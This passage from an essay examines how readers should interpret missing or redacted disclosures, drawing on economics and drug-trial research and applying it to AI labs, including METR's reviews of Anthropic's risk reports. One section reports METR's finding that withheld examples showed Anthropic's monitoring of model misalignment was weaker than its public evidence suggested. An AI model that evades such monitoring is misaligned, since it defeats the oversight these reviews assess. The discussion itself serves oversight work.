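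A redaction is easier to interpret than a result nobody knows about, because readers can see that something is missing. The missing passage might be a trade secret or instructions for an attack, so readers can't safely assume that it is unfavorable, as the unraveling argument would suggest. A trusted outsider who has read it can tell them whether it matters without revealing its contents.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done this for several of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from marked exceptions, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore ignore most of the redactions.

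This works only if the lab can't choose which reviews the public sees. Suppose an evaluator would write 60 favourable reviews and 40 critical ones, and labs block half of the critical ones. The public then sees 80 reviews, of which 75% are favourable, even though every published review is honest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators keep control of their findings and say whether any redaction was material to those findings.

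A trusted reader can also accept a lab's conclusion while rejecting its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests, reassured METR. The gap between the report's evidence and its conclusion suggested poor analysis more than hidden danger.

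The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

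Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR said it changed none of its conclusions. The veto would be a bigger concern if the review had been full of praise, because readers would wonder whether Anthropic had removed criticism. The finding that Anthropic's hidden evidence was worse than its public evidence is quite believable, because the company let it through when it could have blocked it. But the review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report, so METR could not look for problems that Anthropic had also left out of that version.

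METR had far more access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

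Most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping competitors is a disclosure cost of the kind Verrecchia described, and it would apply even if the hidden evidence were flattering. This explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders can't check how much of the redacted material would help a rival.

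Readers have some evidence of the direction in which the secret material differs from the public material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

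Grossman's advice about vague sellers would have worked well here. The public statement was consistent with a figure of either 1.2 or 1.9. A sceptic worried about fast progress would have assumed the higher figure, because a company with a figure of 1.2 would have said so, and this assumption would have almost exactly matched Anthropic's own estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The private evidence therefore suggested faster progress than the public version of the report did. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team was not unanimous. METR also had not tried the unreleased models, since it worked from records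 and interviews.

Neither review suggests that Anthropic used redactions to hide a weak model. In October the withheld examples pointed to poorer control over the models, and in November the private figures pointed to faster progress. Together, the findings are more worrying, because the October reassurance rested mainly on the models' limited abilities. If those abilities are now growing twice as fast, a judgement that would once have held for a year may need rechecking after six months.

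## Evidence from companies, consumers and experiments

A sceptic would have made a roughly correct guess from Anthropic's vague statement on the speed of its research, but unraveling requires most of an audience to be that sceptical. Economists have looked for such scepticism in laboratories, cinemas and stock markets. Investors seem to be more sceptical than consumers.

### People who trust silence too much

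Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument with a game played for money. In this smaller version of the earlier benchmark example, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or sends nothing. Senders can't lie. They earn more when the receiver guesses a high number, while receivers earn more when they guess accurately. If everyone followed the argument to the end, receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw nothing.

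In practice, senders showed the high numbers and hid the low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender hid the number. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 on average when the number is hidden. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then gain by hiding it, so the hidden numbers average 1.5 and receivers overestimate them by one point. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld, which suggests that they noticed the receivers' trust and exploited it.

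Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback about what senders had hidden. Customers of an AI lab get some feedback, because they can try a model after reading the announcement. But people may never learn how an unreleased model scored, so they have little chance to find out that they were too trusting.

Players in a laboratory are new to the game and have little at stake, whereas film audiences have had years of practice. Studios normally show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it, which the trade calls a cold opening. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them. The missing reviews were a good indication that a film was bad, since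 critics later gave the withheld films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

If audiences had understood this, a withheld film should have earned about as much as a reviewed film of the same quality. Instead, withheld films earned about 34% more over their American run, after adjusting for quality, budget, advertising, number of cinemas and other differences. The average withheld film earned $25 million, so the premium was worth roughly $6 million. Viewers also rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of comparable quality, as one would expect if some viewers had bought tickets they would not have bought after reading a review. The premium was smaller in Mexico, where films usually opened later and American reviews were already available.

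Brown and colleagues explain this with a model in which people follow the unraveling argument for only a few steps. A moviegoer who takes no steps expects a withheld film to be of average quality, or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who takes one step realises that studios would withhold only films below 50, so expects 25. This model fitted the box-office figures better than one in which everyone follows the argument to the end.

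The paper discusses weaknesses in the study. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they never withheld a very good one, so the premium may not be the effect of withholding. For example, a studio might withhold a bad film that sells well because of a brilliant trailer. But withheld films with expensive marketing tended to earn less, which counts against that explanation. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), an earlier paper on much the same films, put the premium at 10–30%. The premium also came mostly from the later years. Studios withheld about 6% of films from 2000 to 2005, when the premium was small enough to be due to chance, and about 18% from 2006 to 2009, when it was large.

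Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned faster than audiences. This is plausible because a studio can look up the box office revenue of every withheld film, while a moviegoer can learn only from the few disappointing ones they have seen. AI labs have the same advantage over their customers.

Many moviegoers probably never knew that the reviews were missing. The figures can't separate these people from those who noticed but drew no conclusion. With AI models, a headline saying that a lab has released one without a system card would be enough for people who hadn't noticed, but people who don't see why that matters would also need an explanation.

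### Buyers choosing between AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose between AI systems of hidden quality. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin mark was cancerous. For each decision, participants could rely on themselves or on one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

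Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the poor systems also had a good label, like a model that does well on a benchmark and badly in real use. The last column of the table shows how the labels affected earnings from one task of ten decisions, in which a participant could earn at most 300 coins.

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance that a well-labelled system is poor | Extra earnings with labels |
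|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 33% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 75% | 8 coins (could be chance) |

The labels didn't lead people to use AI more often, but they helped people avoid poor systems. They helped much less when nine in ten systems were poor, because most systems with good labels were then poor too. A good benchmark score is likewise weaker evidence in a market where many models have both good scores and serious hidden faults.

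A final group, which faced nine poor systems, saw enough information to identify the good one every time. They earned about 91 coins more per task than people without labels, but still delegated only 58% of their decisions to the AI, even though earlier studies suggested that people would get just 50–60% of such decisions right by themselves. Full disclosure helped a lot, but many people didn't act on it, perhaps because they were overconfident or wanted to stay in control.

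Erlei and colleagues decided what buyers saw, so their experiment tests how well people use information they are given, not how they interpret a seller's silence. Participants who saw no labels learned after every decision whether they had been right, but this feedback hardly improved their estimates of how many systems were poor. They guessed too high when poor systems were rare and too low when poor systems were common.

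### How often companies hide bad news

Investors have more reason than moviegoers to ask why a company is quiet. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for evidence of withheld bad news in share prices. If managers release good news as it arrives but withhold bad news, the share price will reflect much of the good news before the official announcement, while investors will learn the bad news all at once. For example, if good news is worth 10% of the share price and 6 points of that are already reflected in the price, the announcement adds only the remaining 4 points. Withheld bad news of the same size lowers the price by the full 10% when it is announced.

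The study found that prices reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. *The Effect of News*, a short review of the study, says the news consisted of dividend changes and managers' forecasts, and the analysis tested four competing explanations. The gap between the reactions narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that stopped companies from telling favoured investors first. This fits the idea that good news had been leaking.

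This method can't show what managers knew or when they knew it. The large price falls also don't prove that investors had been naive. If most silent companies have nothing to hide, even a perfectly sceptical investor will be surprised when one turns out to have been hiding something. The fall in Meta's share price after the Avocado leak is ambiguous in the same way.

Managers can also release bad news when it will attract less notice. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) describes a study which found that executives report good news quickly but hold bad news until the media are full of bad economic news. A lab could likewise publish a poor safety result in a week when a rival has a worse one. But lateness isn't a reliable sign of trouble. UCLA Anderson Review's *Upside Earnings Surprise Issued Late* cites research finding that nearly 30% of companies that unexpectedly delayed their quarterly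 results went on to beat expectations. It says some of these companies may have used the extra time for accounting tricks. A lab that misses an expected launch date can similarly use the extra weeks to test more variants and pick the best score.

*How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020) uses managers' annual earnings forecasts to estimate how much corporate silence is deliberate. In about 35 of every 100 opportunities to publish a forecast, managers face an obstacle to disclosure, such as having no information. In the other 65, they withhold what they know 17% of the time, or in about 11 cases. Managers are therefore silent in about 46 cases, and in 11 of those, or 24%, they are deliberately withholding information.

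Managers hide less than the simple version of Dye's model predicts. With a 65% chance of having information and evenly spread scores, the formula from that example predicts that informed managers hide 37% of their results, more than twice the estimated rate. One likely reason is that a company's situation tends to last. If it had a forecast last year, investors will be fairly sure that it has one this year, so its silence will look worse. Some of the better evidence that a real audience punishes silence comes from Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, who calculate that managers' concern for the share price cuts deliberate withholding by a third, because investors become more sceptical of a company that goes quiet.

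These figures depend on a model that estimates what managers knew from their pattern of forecasts. In an earlier version that used quarterly forecasts, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic reported wide ranges of 30–46% for obstacles and 4.3–20.7% for deliberate withholding. For between a third and two-thirds of firms, they rejected the idea that managers were reporting strategically.

The 24% figure is too low for a standard benchmark on a finished AI model, since a large lab has almost certainly run that benchmark. The figure may be a more reasonable starting point for an unusual safety test that the lab might never have tried.

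*Is Silence Golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) compared American companies that stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance with others that continued. Those that stopped had been performing worse and were in less predictable businesses. Some announced the decision, while others stopped without saying so. The companies that announced it tended either to expect no good news or to have long-term investors who cared little about quarterly forecasts. Share prices fell on average around the announcements, and analysts' later forecasts became less accurate.

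In theory, a company that commits to silence before it knows its results reveals nothing about them. But these companies already had some idea of what their results would be. If a lab stops publishing its results on a test after years of reporting them, outsiders should check how its recent models did before accepting that this is only a change of policy.

Assuming the worst about a vague statement can also be a mistake. Call, Hribar and colleagues surveyed managers who give earnings guidance as a range. About 60% said they privately expected a result above the middle of their published range, and fewer than 7% expected one below it. Managers seem to prefer a cautious forecast they can beat. A lab might also play down its next model so that the launch exceeds expectations, and a sceptical reader would then underestimate the model.

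Companies can learn that withholding information hurts them. In 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, an American newspaper for investors, began a quarterly supplement on streetcar companies, which could choose whether to report their earnings in it. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) reports that about a quarter left their earnings out of the first issue. By the eighth, in November 1896, almost all of them were reporting. The better companies among those still withholding tended to start reporting first, so the average quality of the rest kept falling, as it does in each round of the unraveling argument.

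Companies' need for money might also have changed during those years, but the pattern held after adjusting for fundraising and competition. Bourveau and colleagues admit that other theories of learning could explain it equally well. Conditions were also unusually good for unraveling, because every company had the same simple business, investors wanted the same number from each, and the newspaper printed a new issue every quarter. AI labs publish scores on a few common benchmarks at each launch, and a newcomer could soon learn that leaving one out looks bad. But safety tests differ between labs and change between models, which gives labs and readers much less chance to learn.

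### Poor results and genuine secrets

American companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, but may ask to remove commercially sensitive details. Investors can see that something is missing, as they can with a redacted safety report. In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) predicted that these gaps would make investors more afraid of trading with someone better informed.

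Verrecchia and Weber's measures of trading mostly supported this. When companies redacted contracts, dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices to protect themselves against better-informed traders. Fewer shares changed hands, and a given amount of trading moved the price more. Verrecchia and Weber also found that companies redacted more in competitive industries, which is consistent with protecting secrets, and when they were making losses, which is consistent with hiding poor results. Companies redacted less when they were issuing long-term debt, and a lab that needs outside money has the same reason to be open.

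*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* uses short selling, in which investors profit when a share price falls, to separate the two motives. When short sellers were unusually active, companies that asked to redact a contract went on to have worse profits and share returns, and a greater risk of a share-price crash. When short selling was low, companies that redacted went on to do better. The first group seems to have been hiding bad news, and the second protecting something valuable.

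The study describes only averages, and a company might attract short sellers for reasons unrelated to the missing details. But the method should work for studying AI labs. Outsiders can look for warning signs that the lab doesn't control, such as complaints from partners or departures from its safety team, and follow what happens to the model. A redaction from a lab with several of these signs deserves more suspicion than the same redaction from a lab with none. Over the next year, leaks, incidents and external test results may show whether the suspicion was right.

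Companies may also redact more honestly when a regulator can read what they remove. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) studied a 2019 change under the FAST Act that reduced the SEC's oversight of redactions. Companies then redacted more often, and insider trading became more pronounced, so at least some of what they removed mattered to investors. However, other things changed for companies in those years, and the extra redactions could include harmless ones that had previously not been worth the paperwork.

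### When disclosure became compulsory

If voluntary disclosure already revealed everything, making it compulsory would change little. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, tested this with supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label. The dressings without one varied widely in fat, so shoppers could infer from a missing label that a dressing wasn't low in fat, but not how much fat it had. Once all dressings had labels, the fattest ones lost significant market share.

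This result shows that under voluntary labelling, companies had withheld information that shoppers would use, even though it was cheap to print and shoppers could rely on it. It doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose two unlabelled dressings contain 12 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly expect 15 on average. When the labels appear, even these shoppers will switch from the second dressing to the first.

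Another problem with a before-and-after comparison is that the labels arrived when the public was very concerned about fat, so shoppers might have moved away from the fattest dressings anyway. Manufacturers could also change their recipes, prices and advertising at the same time. Sales figures can't show whether anyone became healthier. Still, the finding agrees with the wider research on nutrition labels that Erlei and colleagues summarise, in which good products tend to have voluntary labels, bad ones often don't, and compulsory labels shift demand.

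*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) examined a similar change for investors. Companies listed on American stock exchanges had faced disclosure requirements since 1934. The 1964 amendments extended them to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange. Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, the shares of the most affected companies gained 11.5–22.1% more than those of comparable listed companies. The affected companies' shares gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

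Investors therefore seem to have thought the requirements were worth more than they cost the companies. The larger estimate covers a long period, so other events could have affected the two groups differently. The smaller one covers only a few weeks, but by then investors had known for some time that the rules were coming.

Greenstone and colleagues also could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders, who would have found it harder to enrich themselves under the new rules. If some of it did, shareholders gained partly because managers behaved better when people were watching. A lab that has to publish the results of a safety test might likewise make its next model safer before testing it. But share prices measure only what shareholders gain, and a rule on dangerous models could be worthwhile even if shareholders lost money.

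### Where AI labs differ

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic could average over many companies, but only a few labs build frontier models, too few to estimate a reliable withholding rate. A small industry is easier to follow closely, though. An analyst can list what each lab reported last time and notice at once when a lab stops reporting something.

Expert observers help most when a few of them can change the outcome for everybody. In a stock market, well-informed traders can push a price down even if most shareholders haven't noticed a missing test. In a cinema, critics who know that a film is being withheld from them can't stop trusting customers from buying tickets. A lab about to sell shares is closer to the stock market case, and one that sells a popular app is closer to the cinema, so the same missing result could hurt a lab's reputation with investors and barely affect its reputation with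 the public.

Because results often leak, a lab's long silence is less suspicious than it would be in a field with few leaks. In the earlier example with a 75% chance that a lab has a score, 25 of the 50 silent labs were hiding a low one. Suppose that within six months 60% of the hidden scores leak, as Meta's test results for Avocado did. That exposes 15 labs and leaves 35 silent. Only 10 of those are hiding a score, so the share falls from 50% to 29%. This applies only to results that many people have seen. A safety test known to five employees is much less likely to leak, so silence about its result remains suspicious for longer.

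The harm from a dangerous model also falls partly on people who never bought it. A disappointed moviegoer can warn others or stay home next time, but if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the model's ordinary customers may remain satisfied, and their reviews will not reveal the danger. Even customers who see a missing safety result as a bad sign may buy the model anyway, because other people bear most of the risk. Evidence from consumers is therefore a better guide to how markets treat weak models than to how they treat dangerous ones.

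In nearly all of these studies, silence could hide only one kind of bad news, so the studies don't test whether people can tell danger from weakness. They do suggest that many people would ignore the silence and keep their earlier opinion of the lab. Those people would then underestimate the chance of weakness at a lab like Lab A, which usually trailed its rivals, and the chance of danger at one like Lab B, which usually led.

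## Evidence from drug trials and shelved drugs

Medicine is a closer comparison, since a company may hold back a drug either because it harms patients or because it doesn't work. The company sees the trial results first, as an AI lab does with its model's test results. Regulators, courts and researchers have later obtained many of the results that companies withheld, so we can check what they showed.

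Ineffective drugs are like weak AI models, and harmful drugs are like dangerous ones. Ineffectiveness and harm are harder to separate in medicine, though, because regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its harms. Patients may accept severe nausea from a drug that extends their lives, but not from one that barely relieves a headache.

### Trials missing from the journals

To sell a drug in the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires it to report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so the company can't hide a trial or change what the trial was meant to measure. Medical journals receive only what the company chooses to send them.

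In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what journals had published, to find what was missing. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). They counted a trial as positive if the FDA had found that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main outcome. The table gives each drug group's average advantage over a placebo in standard deviations.

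| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Advantage over placebo, according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Advantage over placebo, according to FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Companies published nearly all the positive trials of the older drugs, but they left most of the negative ones unpublished or made them look successful. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalysed the 2008 data, counts 23 unpublished trials and 51 published ones, only 4 of which were reported as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 92% of trials had succeeded, when the true figure was about half.

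A sceptical doctor could have guessed that the journal figures were too high, but not by how much for each drug. On average, they needed cutting by about a quarter, but the right cut was 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% for nefazodone. A doctor who cut every figure by a quarter would therefore have underrated fluoxetine and overrated nefazodone.

Among the newer drugs, vilazodone had the largest gap. Its maker published two positive trials and left five negative ones unpublished. Suppose a drug that works succeeds in half of its trials, while a useless one succeeds in 1 in 40 by luck. Two successes in two trials would then favour the view that the drug works by 400 to 1, but two successes in seven would favour it by only about 14 to 1. The FDA knew about all seven trials when it approved vilazodone, so the drug seems to work, but less well than the published trials alone suggested.

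Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, did appear in a journal, but in a single article that combined them. Its analysis also departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. The separate, negative results came five pages into the results section.

Reporting seems to have improved. For the two most recent drugs, the published articles matched the FDA's conclusions on every trial. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials and posting results probably helped, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have changed companies' habits anyway. The newer group contains only four drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

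### Study 329

The antidepressant comparison covers only how well the drugs worked, but Study 329 shows how a company can also hide harm. In this trial, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested paroxetine (Paxil) on 275 young people with depression. A 2001 journal article implied that the drug was safe and effective for them.

*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how a medical communications company wrote the article from a summary of the trial report, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use that regulators had not approved. The trial had not shown that the drug was safe or effective.

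In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. Other researchers later obtained the original forms recording what had happened to 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that these researchers moved some harmful events to more serious categories. For example, the company had recorded some suicidal thoughts or behaviour as "mood lability". The reanalysis confirmed that the trial showed neither efficacy nor safety.

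The evidence suggested that paroxetine was both weak and dangerous for this group, so it would have been a mistake to ask which one it was. People also had little reason to ask, because the company had published what looked like good news. Unraveling depends on the assumption that a company can stay silent but can't mislead, which didn't hold here.

Posting a summary of the results would not have solved this, because the company had sorted the events wrongly before counting them. An AI lab that publishes only its number of "serious" incidents leaves readers with the same problem. They also need the lab's definition of "serious" and preferably a sample of the incidents it decided not to count.

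GlaxoSmithKline later had to post the results of all the trials it sponsored, so *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could analyse a complete set of paroxetine trials. But old articles remain in circulation. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) still had to examine how much unreliable older trials were affecting estimates for adolescents.

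### What companies say about a rejected drug

When the FDA decides that it can't approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For many years it kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients depended on the company's account. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases.

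The letters show how often danger and weakness occur together. BioPharma Dive reported that 48% cited concerns about both safety and efficacy and 13% cited neither, which leaves 39% that cited only one. Of the letters that cited at least one of these concerns, 55% cited both.

The companies told the public little of this. The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters. Lurie and colleagues also identified 687 separate criticisms in the letters. Press releases matched only 93 of them, or 14%, according to *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

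The figures for each type of criticism make it possible to test whether a company's silence helps outsiders to tell danger from weakness.

| | Efficacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms in the letters | 191 | 150 |
| Criticisms that press releases matched | 30 (16%) | 22 (15%) |
| Criticisms that companies left out | 161 | 128 |

Efficacy accounts for 56.0% of the criticisms in the table and 55.7% of those the companies left out. Companies were about equally unwilling to mention either kind of criticism, so an investor who knew that a company had omitted one would have learned almost nothing about which kind it was.

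Counting criticisms gives a minor complaint the same weight as a fatal one. A company that left out nine small points but admitted the main one would score badly without misleading anyone. However, the companies also left out some very serious points. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) says that only one press release did.

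Companies were more open about what they had to do next. Of the 32 letters that asked for a new clinical trial, 59% had a matching statement in a press release. A new trial takes a long time and has to recruit patients, so investors would soon have noticed it anyway. But announcing a trial doesn't reveal the underlying problem, since the FDA may want more evidence that the drug works or that it is safe.

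Companies say even less when outsiders aren't expecting a decision. The FDA can refuse to begin reviewing an application if it is too poor, and these refusals come early and attract less attention. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals, and 5% of the reasons. This fits Dye's model, in which a company can keep quiet more safely when investors don't know that it has any news.

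The FDA may also reject a drug because nobody knows whether it is good. *Scientific and regulatory reasons for delay and denial of FDA approval* (2014) distinguishes drugs that performed badly from those whose makers submitted too little information for the FDA to decide. The equivalent for an AI model is a lab that has not run the right safety tests, a possibility outsiders will overlook if they consider only danger and weakness.

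Withdrawing an application can hide the reason too. *New drug submissions in Canada* looked at 272 new drugs that Canada's regulator considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Companies withdrew 14 submissions, 11 of them after the regulator had found problems that would have prevented approval. The public knew about the withdrawals, but the regulator generally published few or no details of those problems.

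All of these drugs had reached a regulator. A company that drops a drug before that stage receives no rejection letter, and can describe the decision as a change of business priorities whether the drug was harmful, ineffective or unprofitable. Rejected drugs may also be better than those dropped earlier, because the company thought they had a chance of approval. The mix of problems in the FDA's letters is therefore a poor guide to why companies shelve drugs in general.

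### Publishing the rejection letters

Europe's regulator has to publish its reasons for rejecting a drug. In 2010, the FDA's transparency task force proposed releasing complete response letters, which explain why the agency declined to approve a drug, but the agency didn't act after companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information. The FDA published a set of letters in July 2025, then added 89 more in September and promised to release new ones in real time, according to the sources listed by Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication on drug safety.

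The policy has not been very stable. The FDA paused the releases in April 2026 after lawyers for an unnamed drug company filed a petition, according to Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner (*An Incomplete Response*, Pharmaceutical Online). The agency confirmed the pause in July, then resumed publication days later. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. But by 2 December the FDA had posted two letters from November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

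One of those letters rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics. This was a case of weakness. The drug had initially failed to extend survival in one form of the disease, and Summit's shares fell after the decision, according to *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026). Summit did give the reason in its announcement, saying that the FDA wanted a statistically significant survival benefit, and added that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one.

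Hobbs advises companies to write their announcements as if investors will soon read the letter. If companies follow this advice, publication will make them more candid before anyone sees the FDA's version. We can't tell from Summit's announcement whether this is happening, because the company might have given the same reason under the old policy. Researchers could test it by repeating Lurie and colleagues' comparison with letters sent since 2025. If the releases now match far more than 14% of the criticisms, the threat of publication is probably making companies more candid.

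Publishing the letters also has drawbacks. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argues that releasing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. According to the article's headline, it could also hinder discussions between the agency and companies. Removing trade secrets takes time, and companies may disagree with the FDA about what counts as one. Still, these objections concern how much of a letter to release and when. A single sentence saying whether the FDA was worried about safety, efficacy or missing evidence would reveal very few secrets and clarify what press releases usually leave unclear.

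### Making companies register trials and post results

Publishing a regulator's letters reveals problems after a company has applied for approval. Registration starts earlier, when a company or university enters a trial in a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, and states the main outcome it plans to measure. If no results appear, anyone can see that they are missing.

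ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would reject unregistered trials. Registrations then rose by 73% in five months of 2005, according to Turner and colleagues. In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA), which requires many trials to be registered and their results posted, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The rule that settled exactly which trials the law covered didn't take effect until 2017.

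*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers every trial that was clearly due under that rule by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 40.9% had posted results on time and 63.8% had posted them either on time or late. Monthly compliance stopped improving in mid-2018. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

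DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have fined sponsors over $4 billion in total, at more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. They found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the rule. When they asked about this in 2018, an FDA official replied that the agency wanted voluntary compliance and would concentrate on high-risk trials and repeat offenders. Turner and colleagues still described enforcement as lax in January 2022, when the uncollected fines had passed $5 billion.

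When so many organisations break a rule, breaking it is weak evidence of bad news. Suppose half of all trials have negative results, and a university fails to post 60% of its results regardless of outcome. A missing result from that university is still 50% likely to be negative. Suppose a company fails to post 5% of its positive results and 35% of its negative ones. A missing result from the company is 87.5% likely to be negative, even though the company breaks the law much less often.

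DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely than universities to post trial results on time, but once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely to stay missing. Deliberate withholding would explain this, but so would companies losing interest in products they had abandoned.

Results for successful drugs are much easier to find. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had posted results for 10% of the trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 of those it covered. Among trials without a positive result, 10 of the 29 from before the law went unpublished, compared with none of the 6 from afterwards. Six trials is a small sample. Companies that have dropped a drug also have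 less reason to maintain good relations with the FDA than companies with a newly approved one, so the law may work least well for shelved drugs.

The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that FDAAA's requirements don't cover most of them, including the earliest drug trials, which mainly test safety. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials in October 2020 but could identify only four that the law covered. The true number covered was probably higher, because a court had ruled in February 2020 that the reporting duty also applied to older trials.

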